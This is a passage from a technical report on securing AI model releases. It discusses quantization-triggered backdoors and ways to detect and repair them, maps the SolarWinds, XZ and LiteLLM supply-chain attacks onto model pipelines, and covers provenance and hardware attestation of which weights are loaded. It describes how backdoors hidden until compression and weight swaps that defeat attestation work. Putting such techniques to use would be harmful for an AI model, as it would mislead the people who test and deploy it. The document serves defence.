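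Users will run compressed versions of a model even if its developer leaves compression to volunteers. The developer can instead compress the model in the most popular formats before release and test the results.

### Comparing outputs before and after conversion

Running the same inputs through the full-precision and compressed models lets a reviewer find changes without knowing the right answers, because the full-precision model supplies the reference. This works especially well for the planted behavior in the translation experiments. At a reversal rate of 55.96%, if each term reverses independently, the compressed model has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of reversing none of ten friend-or-foe terms. The reviewer can catch this sabotage without suspecting it, as long as some of the inputs mention friends and enemies.

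Comparing a quantized model's replies with the original's word for word would raise too many false alarms. Kaya's 8-bit copies had almost the same prediction error as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies matched exactly. A single different token early in a reply can change the rest of it. The judgment of whether a reply was harmful also changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, although the overall rate of harmful replies stayed almost the same.

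The better measure is whether the changes go mostly one way. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, 68 of the 562 prompts got a harmful reply only from the 4-bit copy and 33 only from the original. If compression had no net effect, the 101 changed prompts would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 68 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected count. Treating the two results as separate samples would give only about 2.6 standard deviations, because it ignores that both models answered the same prompts.

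A reviewer also needs to know how much change to expect from compression without tampering. Kaya uses an 8-bit copy as the baseline. This is suitable for accidental changes, since none of his 8-bit copies shifted a rate significantly after he corrected for the number of tests. It's less suitable if someone may have prepared the model to misbehave once compressed, because Dardini and colleagues' 8-bit versions misbehaved as well. A laboratory can instead use the same tool to compress an earlier checkpoint it trusts and measure the change.

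Prediction error on harmless text is not enough by itself to detect changes in a model's behavior. Kaya built a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the usual rounding error. Its prediction error rose by only 0.005 per token, which a routine check would probably miss, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Like any behavioral test, this comparison can miss a hidden behavior that needs a secret phrase as well as compression.

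### Repeating the conversion independently

To check that nobody altered the model during conversion, a second person repeats the conversion from the approved checkpoint and compares the digest of the result with that of the shipped file. Plain rounding involves no random choices, so the digests should match if both people used the same converter version and settings.

The record of the original conversion must therefore include the digest of the approved checkpoint, the converter's exact version, the format and the group size. For AWQ or GPTQ, it must also include the sample text and any random seed. Those methods do much more arithmetic than plain rounding, so the second run should use the same kind of machine, as with a merge. If the converter writes a date or folder name into the file, comparing the digests of each block of weights avoids a false mismatch, but the reviewer must still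 check the rest of the file.

If the digests of a model quantized by simple rounding don't match, the reviewer can look at individual weights. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a weight by more than half the scale. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3, so a stored value of 0.4 means something other than rounding changed it. AWQ and GPTQ don't always choose the nearest value, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

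Repeating the conversion can also expose a tampered converter. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, cite two recent attacks that plant a backdoor by changing the compression tool's code. Whoever repeats the conversion should get the tool from a different source, because two runs of the same tampered copy would produce matching digests. If the tool's build is reproducible, they can check the build too.

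This check can't detect weights that someone prepared before approval, because a correct conversion of a prepared checkpoint gives the same malicious file every time and the digests match. It also can't detect whether ordinary rounding has weakened the model's refusals. The three checks work best together, as the table shows.

| Problem | Safety tests on the shipped file | Same inputs before and after | Repeated conversion |
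|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the file during conversion | Only if the tests trigger the change | Only if the inputs trigger it | Yes |
| Someone prepared the approved weights to misbehave once compressed | Only if the tests cover that behavior | Only if the inputs touch on it | No |
| Ordinary rounding weakened refusals | Yes, if the tests include refusals | Yes, if the inputs include harmful requests | No |

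Outsiders usually can't repeat a published model's compression because the software records are missing, as Liu and Tsai found. A laboratory checking its own release can record everything as it works, and plain rounding of even a very large model takes little computing compared with testing it.

### Repairing a suspect model

Two repair methods published in 2026 try to remove hidden behavior from a model designed to misbehave after compression. Both need the full-precision weights and a compressed copy.

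QVec, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, borrows from task arithmetic. Researchers in that field subtract the weights of one version of a model from those of another, and treat the difference as a direction that represents what changed in the model's behavior. Yang and colleagues apply this to the change made by rounding. They subtract the original weights W from the compressed weights Q(W), move the original a little in the opposite direction, and compress it again:

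δ = Q(W) − W, W′ = W − αδ

α sets how far to move. The table shows the effect on three weights with a scale of 0.1 and an α of 0.3.

| Original weight | Stored before repair | δ | Weight after the move | Stored after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.3 | +0.04 | 0.248 | 0.2 |
| 0.29 | 0.3 | +0.01 | 0.287 | 0.3 |
| 0.34 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.352 | 0.4 |

Weights near the edge of their rounding interval cross into the next one, so the new compressed file differs from the one the attacker prepared. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, about 23% of them cross at this setting. Each of these has a larger rounding error than before, which probably explains much of the method's loss of quality.

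In Yang and colleagues' tests, QVec reduced the rate at which an 8-bit Gemma-2B model inserted an attacker's chosen keyword from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same rate as at full precision. The model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 39.3% to 38.2%. Under NF4, the score fell further, from 38.9% to 31.9%. Against an attack that made the 4-bit model refuse harmless requests, QVec reduced refusals from 60.7% to 10.3%, still well above the 2.4% at full precision. For one image model, no value of α kept accuracy within the strictest limit, so the method left the model unrepaired.

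A real defender would find it hard to choose α. Yang and colleagues search for a value that preserves accuracy and, where samples of the attack are available, best suppresses it. A defender who doesn't know what the hidden behavior is can't measure whether it is gone.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a method that doesn't require that knowledge. They run the compressed model on 50 ordinary prompts. At each layer they tested, they feed the same input to the full-precision and compressed versions and record the difference between the outputs. Using the same input matters because it separates the error made in that layer from errors passed on by earlier ones. They then find the directions in which the outputs differ most, using the singular value decomposition described in the previous section, and add a small correction that restores the full-precision result in those directions:

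repaired output = Q(z) + (F(z) − Q(z))P

Here z is the layer's input, F and Q are the layer's full-precision and compressed versions, and P keeps only the chosen directions. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter but comes from a direct calculation instead of training.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on four models of up to about 3 billion weights, with three attacks, three kinds of hidden behavior and three compression formats. In most settings, the version that corrects every recorded direction reduced the attacks' average success rate to below 4%. The main exception, with an average success rate of 11.34%, was an attack that made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmless requests. MMLU scores were 0.89 to 3.20 points higher than those of the unrepaired compressed models. Correcting every direction raised average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, which cancels much of the saving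 from compression. A version limited to 32 directions per layer used 2.90 gibibytes but removed slightly less of the hidden behavior.

Seo and colleagues also retested QVec and got much worse results than Yang and colleagues had reported. QVec lowered MMLU by 4.87 to 11.44 points across the four models. An attack that plants a few extremely large weights, which coarsen the scale for all the others, succeeded 68.17% of the time without a defense, 65.58% with QVec and 0.33% with full ReQOR. However, Seo and colleagues were comparing QVec with their own method, and they fixed α at 0.3 for every model instead of searching for the best value. Yang and colleagues had found that QVec cut the success rate of a large-weight attack from 89.7% to 0.33%, but they designed that attack themselves and tested it on only one language model.

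ReQOR copies the behavior of the full-precision model, so it can't remove a backdoor that is already active there. Seo and colleagues had to exclude one test because the full-precision model complied with 66.67% of the harmful requests before any compression. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the method and hides the differences on ordinary prompts. Neither repair method has results for models close to the size of a frontier system.

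### Comparison or repair

A laboratory that holds both the full-precision and compressed versions has everything that either repair method needs, so it could also compare their outputs directly. If the outputs differ greatly, the laboratory can stop the release, keep both files as evidence, and look for whoever prepared the weights. Repairing the model instead would keep those weights in use and create another model with a new digest, which would still have to go through every safety test.

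The laboratory usually has better replacements too, since it can compress an earlier checkpoint or serve the full-precision model until it understands the problem. Earlier checkpoints can also help with detection. Seo and colleagues found that compression changed the internal calculations of backdoored models more than those of clean counterparts. People who download a model rarely have a clean counterpart to compare it with.

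Repair makes more sense for someone who has downloaded a suspicious model, can't get another one and can't ask the developer. It may also suppress a behavior that the comparison missed, since ReQOR works from ordinary prompts and doesn't require anyone to find the behavior first. A laboratory could therefore add it as a precaution, if it does this before testing and includes the correction in the signed release files.

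## Protecting the pipeline that builds the release

Repeating a conversion shows whether its output is right, but a laboratory also has to protect the scripts, machines and accounts that produce the release. Software companies have faced this problem for longer. Their programmers write source code, the readable text of a program, and colleagues review it. Automated software then turns the code into files that computers can run, a step called the build, and packages, signs and uploads them. Engineers call the whole sequence a build pipeline. In the attacks on SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM, users received something other than what the reviewers had approved.

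### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Orion updates released between March and June 2020 contained a backdoor known as SUNBURST that was not in the company's stored source code. About five months after the backdoor's discovery, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had tampered only with the automated build.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a hidden program that the security firm found on a build server while investigating the intrusion for SolarWinds. The program checked every second whether the server was building Orion. If so, it swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. The intruders added safeguards to keep the swap from causing build errors, which developers would have looked into. Anyone inspecting the source files before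 or after the build would have found the approved ones.

SolarWinds then signed the altered update like any other. According to SANS's *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, customers received it from the company's own servers, signed with a valid SolarWinds certificate that SANS did not believe the attackers had compromised.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, reports that the intruders tested their method on an Orion release in October 2019, began inserting the backdoor on February 20, 2020, and removed it in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, almost ten months after the insertion began and about six months after the intruders removed the backdoor. The company later found that they had been in its systems since about January 2019, at least nine months before the October test.

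Some customers noticed odd activity earlier. SolarWinds investigated one case with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause. It also failed to find the cause in a second support case, in November 2020. The company now thinks both may have been related to the backdoor.

FireEye, a security company, found the backdoor after hackers had broken into its own network. According to CyberScoop, FireEye announced in early December that the hackers had stolen its security testing tools. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the wider campaign public on December 13, and a later update attributes the campaign to APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them,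 so most had no signs of a break-in to notice.

Building the same source code on a separate machine and comparing the results would have exposed the change, unless the intruders had also reached that machine. Reviewing the source code more carefully would not have helped.

### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools found in many Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that could compromise SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. Andres Freund, the developer who discovered the backdoor, explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that it came in two parts. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files, which a reviewer cannot read like source code. The rest was in a build script that activated the hidden code and appeared only in the release archives, the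 source code packages that Linux distributions download and build.

Freund wrote that whoever submitted the files was either directly involved or had a severely compromised computer. He thought the latter less likely, because the person had written to several mailing lists about supposed fixes for errors that the backdoor caused. Liguori (2024) replied that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, and that he would not trust even the older archives. Checking signatures therefore did not protect against the backdoor.

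Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates version 5.6.0 to late February and 5.6.1 to March 9. Freund published his findings on March 29, so the backdoor was available for about five weeks. He had noticed that SSH logins on his systems used a lot of processor time and that a debugging tool reported errors. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund says he is not a security researcher, and he might have missed a faster backdoor. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions by then, and most of those were pre-release.

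Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script on the day of release, but many projects add automatically generated files to their archives, so people who build from them expect some differences. Independent rebuilding would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone building from the same archive under the same conditions would have produced the same backdoored program.

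### LiteLLM, 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that programs use to send requests to many companies' AI models, so it often handles the credentials for those services. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index where programmers get Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code was designed to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the user's machine and send them to an outside server.

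Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and technology chief, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to Trivy, a scanner that looks for security problems in the company's code. The pipeline downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up a compromised copy. All the pipeline's steps ran in one shared environment that also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them. The attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their own versions directly, leaving the company's source code on GitHub unchanged.

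Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index and breaks the period into stages. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version automatically.

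Callum McMahon reported the malware to PyPI after confirming it in an isolated container (account linked in Willison, 2026). Comparing the package with the source code would also have exposed the malware. LiteLLM later made that comparison for its earlier releases, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, and reported that every one matched its recorded source.

| Attack | Where the change got in | Time before discovery | Comparison that would have exposed it |
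|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The build server, during the build | Almost ten months | Two builds on separate machines |
| XZ Utils | The release archive and disguised test files | About five weeks | The archive with the repository |
| LiteLLM | The account used to publish packages | 1 hour and 19 minutes | The package with the source code |

### The same weak points in a model release

The machine that merges adapters and quantizes weights has the same role in a model release as the build server in the SolarWinds attack. An intruder who controls it could give the merge script a different adapter for a few minutes and then restore the approved one. Anyone who checked the folder afterward would find the right digest. The merge script should therefore record the digest of the data it loads. Because a compromised machine can record a false digest, a second team should also repeat the merge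 on a machine that the first team cannot reach.

Like the person who published the XZ archives, the engineer who uploads the finished package could change it after review, for example by adding a file or altering the chat template. If that engineer also holds the signing key, the altered package will still have a valid signature. A colleague without upload rights should download the published package and check it against the approved manifest.

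Any outside tool in the pipeline could be compromised as Trivy was. A release may involve a converter, a malware scanner and an evaluation package that installs dozens of others. If any of them runs where the upload password is stored, a compromised copy can steal the password. The thief could then replace the model on a public site without touching the laboratory's systems, and the internal records would look normal. To catch this, the laboratory has to keep checking the public copy after launch, because anyone with the password can replace files at any time.

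### Provenance and SLSA

Provenance is a record of how a file was produced. For software, it names the source code, build system and other inputs. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for these records and the systems that create them. In October 2023, Google proposed applying SLSA to AI models because signatures cannot show whether someone compromised the production process before signing.

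SLSA's build requirements have three levels above zero. The last column of the table applies them to quantizing a model.

| Level | What SLSA requires | What this would mean for a conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a provenance record | The team states which checkpoint, converter and settings it used |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | A shared conversion service signs it, so an engineer cannot simply write one |
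| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | A tampered converter has no access to the key and cannot interfere with other conversions |

Provenance would have helped most against the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious packages did not come from the company's pipeline and would have lacked a valid record from it. PyPI now recommends Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's release workflow a short-lived credential instead of a permanent one and lets users detect a release that did not come from the usual workflow. The record protects only users whose software checks for it.

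If XZ had required every release archive to be built from the repository on a hosted platform, the extra script would have been kept out unless the attacker had committed it to the repository, where others might have noticed it. The disguised test files would still have been there.

Provenance would have been weakest against the SolarWinds attack. A record from the compromised server would have named the correct source version, because the intruders swapped the file only during the build. Level 3 makes a platform harder to break into, but a platform that is broken into can still produce false records with valid signatures.

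Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a provenance record for quantization. It would contain the digests of the original weights, the conversion tool and the compressed file, and a link to the signed record for the original. It would also list the largest and the mean squared rounding error in each layer, so that unusually large errors could reveal tampering. These error figures might catch a clumsy change made during conversion, but they would miss a checkpoint prepared to misbehave once compressed. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, that expired on October 2, 2026.

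### Isolated machines and pinned tools

LiteLLM's owners are splitting their pipeline into four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. If a scanner is compromised again, it should have no access to publishing credentials. Silicon UK's *SolarWinds Unveils New Software Development Process* reports that SolarWinds builds its software in short-lived environments that destroy themselves after one task, so an intruder has no permanent build server to hide on.

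A laboratory can apply the same separation to weights. A malware scanner needs to read a checkpoint but not change it, and neither the scanner nor the converter needs permission to upload anything. The machine that uploads the release should run as little other software as possible. For a closed model, the scanning machine should also have no internet connection, since a compromised scanner could otherwise send the weights out.

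Pinning fixes the exact version of each tool, so the pipeline doesn't download a new one unannounced. A version number alone is not enough, because someone might replace the file it refers to. PyPI recommends lock files that contain a digest for every package, and warns that `pip freeze` records only names and versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because its builders had pinned its packages.

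Teams that pin their tools still have to decide when to update them. PyPI suggests a cooldown, such as refusing any package less than three days old. That would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined within hours, but not XZ 5.6.0, which was available for about five weeks before anyone raised the alarm. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises exempting those.

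Cooldowns are awkward for model releases because a model with a new design may need a converter that someone finished that week. The laboratory can have a second engineer review the new code, then pin the reviewed version. It can also test the new converter on an older model whose correct output it knows, although this test would miss tampering that affects only the new design.

### Reproducible builds

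A build is reproducible if independent parties who start with the same inputs and tools get identical files. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the dates that some tools write into their output.

Silicon UK reports that SolarWinds now builds its software deterministically and in parallel to detect unexpected changes. The company builds in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to carry out the same attack in all three without any shared access. The weakness for outsiders is that all three environments belong to SolarWinds.

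A laboratory could have its release team, its security staff and an outside auditor each merge and quantize the approved checkpoint, using copies of the tools from separate sources, and compare the resulting digests. Any disagreement should stop the release, even if two of the three digests match.

To check a closed model, the auditor would need access to its full-precision weights, which creates another opportunity for theft. Running the auditor's build on an isolated machine inside the laboratory reduces that risk, but gives the laboratory's staff physical access to the machine used to check their work. Anyone can run the same check on an open-weight model using its published full-precision weights.

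### Where the comparison with software fails

Google's proposal treats training as a "build" that turns data into a model, with the training data as a "dependency", meaning an outside component that the build uses. Google concluded that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning, but called for more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) is more critical, arguing that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where a model's data came from, how the model changes over time and how it behaves when running. It also notes that AI pipelines are not deterministic.

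Unlike software, model weights have no readable source. In the SolarWinds and XZ cases, investigators could analyze the malicious code and work out what it did. Google concedes that inspecting a model is not enough to determine whether someone has planted bad behavior in it. XZ is the closest software parallel, because its attacker hid most of the backdoor in compressed files that reviewers could not read. In a model release, nearly everything that determines behavior is in files that reviewers cannot read.

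Nobody can cheaply repeat a large training run, either. If a run used 10,000 processors for 60 days at $2 per processor-hour, repeating it would take 14.4 million processor-hours and cost $28.8 million. The repeat would probably also produce different weights, because the small rounding differences that can affect a repeated merge would grow with every training step, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

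The steps after the last checkpoint are much more like an ordinary software build than training is. Their inputs are fixed files (the approved checkpoint, the adapter, the tools and the settings). Merging and plain rounding are short calculations, and no later training steps can amplify rounding differences in a merge. Even if the whole conversion took an hour on a $20-an-hour server, three independent repetitions would cost $60.

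Google's advice on build platforms also fits the steps between training and release better than it fits training. It suggested that developers could use existing SLSA-enabled build services for models that train without specialized processors. That excludes large language models, but plain quantization does not need such processors, so a laboratory could run it on an ordinary build platform with enough storage or adapt its own platform to the same requirements.

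In this arrangement the approved checkpoint takes the place of source code. A reproducible build can show that the release came from that checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint is harmless, just as a faithful build of the XZ archive would have included the backdoor.

A tampered model could also take longer to notice than the compromised software in these cases. The XZ backdoor slowed logins, SUNBURST contacted an outside server and the LiteLLM malware sent stolen secrets over the network. An edited weight matrix of the same size needs the same number of calculations as the original, so the model runs at the same speed. There may be no technical symptom unless the planted behavior involves a tool or connection that someone monitors.

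### What AI developers have published

In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), an early public commitment, Anthropic said it was implementing both SLSA and the US government's Secure Software Development Framework, along with "two-party control". Under two-party control, no employee has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a colleague for temporary access and gives a reason. Anthropic recommended two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models.

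Two-party control would have hindered a single dishonest engineer, but it protects less against malware already running on a server, as in the SolarWinds attack. Anthropic also wrote that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. That is a fair description of packaging and uploading a model but not of training it, for the reasons above.

The announcement gives no date or target SLSA level for Anthropic's controls and does not specify whether they would cover merging and quantization. The stated goal was a chain of custody that ties a deployed model to the company that developed it. Like an ordinary company signature, that is not enough for a release check, because a checkpoint the company had rejected would also pass.

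More recent public material mostly concerns signing finished files, as NVIDIA does. Tan and colleagues and Sharif published designs in 2026 for recording how a model was made, but these are still proposals. Tan and colleagues describe a "promotion gate" that files must pass before entering a trusted system. The gate checks signed statements about the training code, data, software versions, output digests and security scans, then admits the file, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. It holds files with missing evidence, whereas KServe in its usual setup would load them.

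Their paper contains a plan for testing the gate but no results. After approval, a gate could at least extend the approved-digest rule to the machines that merge and quantize the weights, so that they reject any checkpoint without an approved digest.

A laboratory could publish the record of how the approved checkpoint became the release files without revealing its weights or training data. The record would need to list the digests of the approved checkpoint, any adapter and the release files, give the converter's version and settings, and name the outside party that repeated the conversion. Competitors would learn little beyond which tools the laboratory uses.

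## Proving which weights were tested and which are loaded

A published record of how the approved checkpoint became the release files doesn't show that the company's servers loaded those files. Customers and outside testers of a closed model usually have no files to hash, so they have to trust the company about which weights it tested and which it is running. Some of that trust could be replaced with proof by using trusted execution environments, which are hardware that isolates a computation and can prove to outsiders which software it loaded.

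### How the hardware proves what it loaded

Intel, AMD and Amazon all offer such environments, and some NVIDIA GPUs can work inside one. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory and blocks other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. The proof, called remote attestation, takes five steps:

1. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, from the firmware to the program that will run the model. This digest is the measurement.
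2. The program loads the weights and hashes them inside the environment.
3. The verifier, whoever wants the proof, sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the digest of the weights and the challenge. It uses a private key that no software on the machine is supposed to be able to read.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, confirms that the challenge is the one they sent, and compares both digests with the values they expect.

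Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report on a model's weights like this:

σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

A report is a file, so without a fresh nonce as the challenge, a company could save a report from the day it loaded the approved model and show it to customers for months.

The second step needs the most care, because a program hashes the weights and the hardware attests only to the program. A malicious program could hash the approved file, load a different one and pass the approved digest to the hardware to sign. The verifier therefore has to know what the measured program does. In practice, the company publishes the source code, someone competent reads it, and anyone can rebuild the program from it to confirm that the measurement matches.

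### One digest in two reports

Suppose an auditor tests a model in one environment and the company serves it from another. The table uses the toy release from the section on fingerprints, whose weights file contained only the character 3. The digests are all real SHA-256 values of single characters, shortened to eight hex digits.

| Content of the signed report | Test environment | Server with the approved weights | Server after a swap |
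|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the software | 7902699b | 2c624232 | 2c624232 |
| Digest of the weights | 4e074085 | 4e074085 | 5feceb66 |
| Digest of the tests | 4b227777 | None | None |
| Result | 92% safe answers | None | None |
| Who sent the challenge | Auditor | Customer | Customer |

The digest 4e074085 appears in both the test report and the honest server's report, so the 92% result applies to the weights being used to serve customers. The software measurements differ because testing and serving use different programs. This difference is harmless, but the verifier needs an expected measurement for each program.

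The swapped server's report also has a valid signature, because the hardware signed the digest that the program computed. Customers would notice the swap only by comparing this report with the test report, which they need to get from somewhere the company can't quietly edit, such as a transparency log. With a pair of reports like this, outsiders would have known in December 2024 which o1 checkpoint OpenAI had used in each of its tests.

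Both reports should contain a digest of all the release files, not only the weights, and the verifier should check which settings the serving software applies.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for audits in which the parties don't trust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, the auditor won't reveal the test questions in case the developer trains on them, and both have to use someone else's computers. The design has three protocols, each run in a fresh environment.

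The preparation protocol is optional. In it, the developer checks the environment's report and sends the environment the encrypted full-precision model. The environment quantizes the model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement linking the two digests.

In the audit protocol, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The environment runs the tests in a sandbox, so neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the reporting. It then publishes one overall score and a signed report on the model and the tests.

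In the inference protocol, a server's environment downloads those reports and loads the model. If the model's digest doesn't match, the environment shuts down. Otherwise, users receive each answer with a signed report that links the model, prompt, answer and audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer could take that report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the signed audit report as binding the model and the tests to the result, but their pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and tests and publishes the score separately. If software followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could attach a different score to a genuine report. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this.

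The researchers ran the prototype with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarization and toxic requests, and repeated the tests on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
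| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was 110 times slower. A test that generates 10 million tokens would take one enclave 63 days and cost $580, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of processors without an enclave and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the 21.7 compares the cost of those processors, without the enclave, with the cost of the GPU.

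Most of that slowdown came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. Running in the enclave was only about 10% slower than running on the same number of CPU cores without one. It cost twice as much, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and leave some of its cores to the host system. They expect a version on GPUs that support isolation to cost perhaps 5 times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

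A more serious problem is that the audit may not cover the model that is deployed. The enclave didn't have enough memory for the full-precision model, so the researchers tested a compressed one. They would accept that audit as "a valid approximation" and let the developer deploy the full model. The 7.5-point gap in MMLU accuracy between the enclave and the GPU, which they attribute to lower precision and a shorter context, is already a reason for caution. Compression can also change refusals, so a laboratory should audit the form of the model it will serve.

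Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which in their prototype is Amazon, which also owns the machines. Their published protocols leave out protection against replayed messages, which a real system would need. Users might also extract information about a model's weights through carefully chosen prompts.

They also mention that the system would stop staff from accidentally mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version. Unintentional mismatches between tested and released models are common, so laboratories might use the system more often to prevent these mistakes than to catch saboteurs.

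### Recording the steps between the test and the server

A test report and a server report match only if nobody merged, quantized or converted the model in between. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system designed at Intel Labs that records each step in a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. The software for each step runs in a trusted execution environment, hashes every file it reads and writes, and signs a record of what it did. Each record contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain, which the system stores in a transparency log.

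Anyone checking a model first confirms that the expected parties signed its record and that the digests match known good values. They then check that the approved software performed the recorded step, and follow the chain of records back as far as their policy requires. If an engineer edited the weights outside the pipeline, the edited file would have no record. If someone merged a different adapter, the merge record would contain that adapter's digest instead of the approved one.

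In Atlas, the software hashes the files it reads while running in an environment that the rest of the server can't alter, so the record would probably have contained the digest of the file that intruders swapped during the SolarWinds build. An ordinary record would not have revealed that file.

The evidence that Atlas works is preliminary. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a BERT model and a system for ranking search results, with versions built on models of about 2 billion weights. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. Their prototype relies on Intel processors, and they say that getting proof from GPUs remains difficult, which matters because developers train large models mostly on GPUs. Atlas also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the log and whoever checks the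 records.

Sharif's expired Internet-Draft, which also proposes the record for quantization, would extend the chain to individual answers. Each server would have its own signing key, and a signed deployment record would tie that key to the digest of the weights. The server would then sign every answer together with that digest, a digest of the prompt and the time. Anyone who can copy the key, including the server's operator, could sign answers from any model and attach the approved digest.

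### Checking weights as they load

Someone could still change the weights after the software hashes the file but before the GPU uses them. To prevent this, the program can load the copy it will use into protected memory and hash it there.

Duddu and He measured how much time this takes. Their system lets several parties question private documents without seeing them, but it also has to prove which model answered. They ran three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor, both in their isolated modes. Hashing a model took 58 to 65 seconds. The hardware reports that covered the later questions and answers added at most 0.18% to the running time. To reduce that further, the isolated environment can create its own signing key, have the hardware certify it once, and sign everything afterward with that key.

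The system hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest for every answer, which is fast but doesn't detect later changes. Software outside the environment can't write to the protected memory, but the program inside can. A function for loading an adapter, or a bug that lets a malicious request overwrite memory, could change the model while the reports still showed the startup digest. The simplest precaution is to leave any function that modifies weights out of the serving program. Adding one later would then change the program's measurement.

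Another precaution is to hash the weights again while the server runs. Two of the Atlas researchers propose this in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warning that a stored result goes out of date if someone modifies the weights after the check. They would hash on the GPU, which they estimate would cut the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. One of their example commands repeats the check every 30 seconds. Reading 80 gigabytes of GPU memory at 3 terabytes per second, the paper's figure for high-end GPUs, takes about 27 milliseconds. Even if hashing were ten times slower than reading, it would take less than 1% of each 30-second interval.

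The paper's more ambitious claim, that GPU hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, could be true only of weights already on the GPU, because sending a gigabyte there takes about 31 milliseconds at the connection speed the paper gives. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements of Sentry are firmer evidence that GPU hashing is much faster than CPU hashing. The Intel design also doesn't yet include proof from the hardware, which its developers list as a future capability that depends on a new Intel feature.

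The example code leaves a gap between checking the model and loading it. It reads the model file once to hash it, then opens the file again to load it. If someone replaced the file between the two reads, the check would pass on one model and the server would run another. Loading the model from the hashed bytes already in memory would avoid this.

### Giving the decryption key only to approved machines

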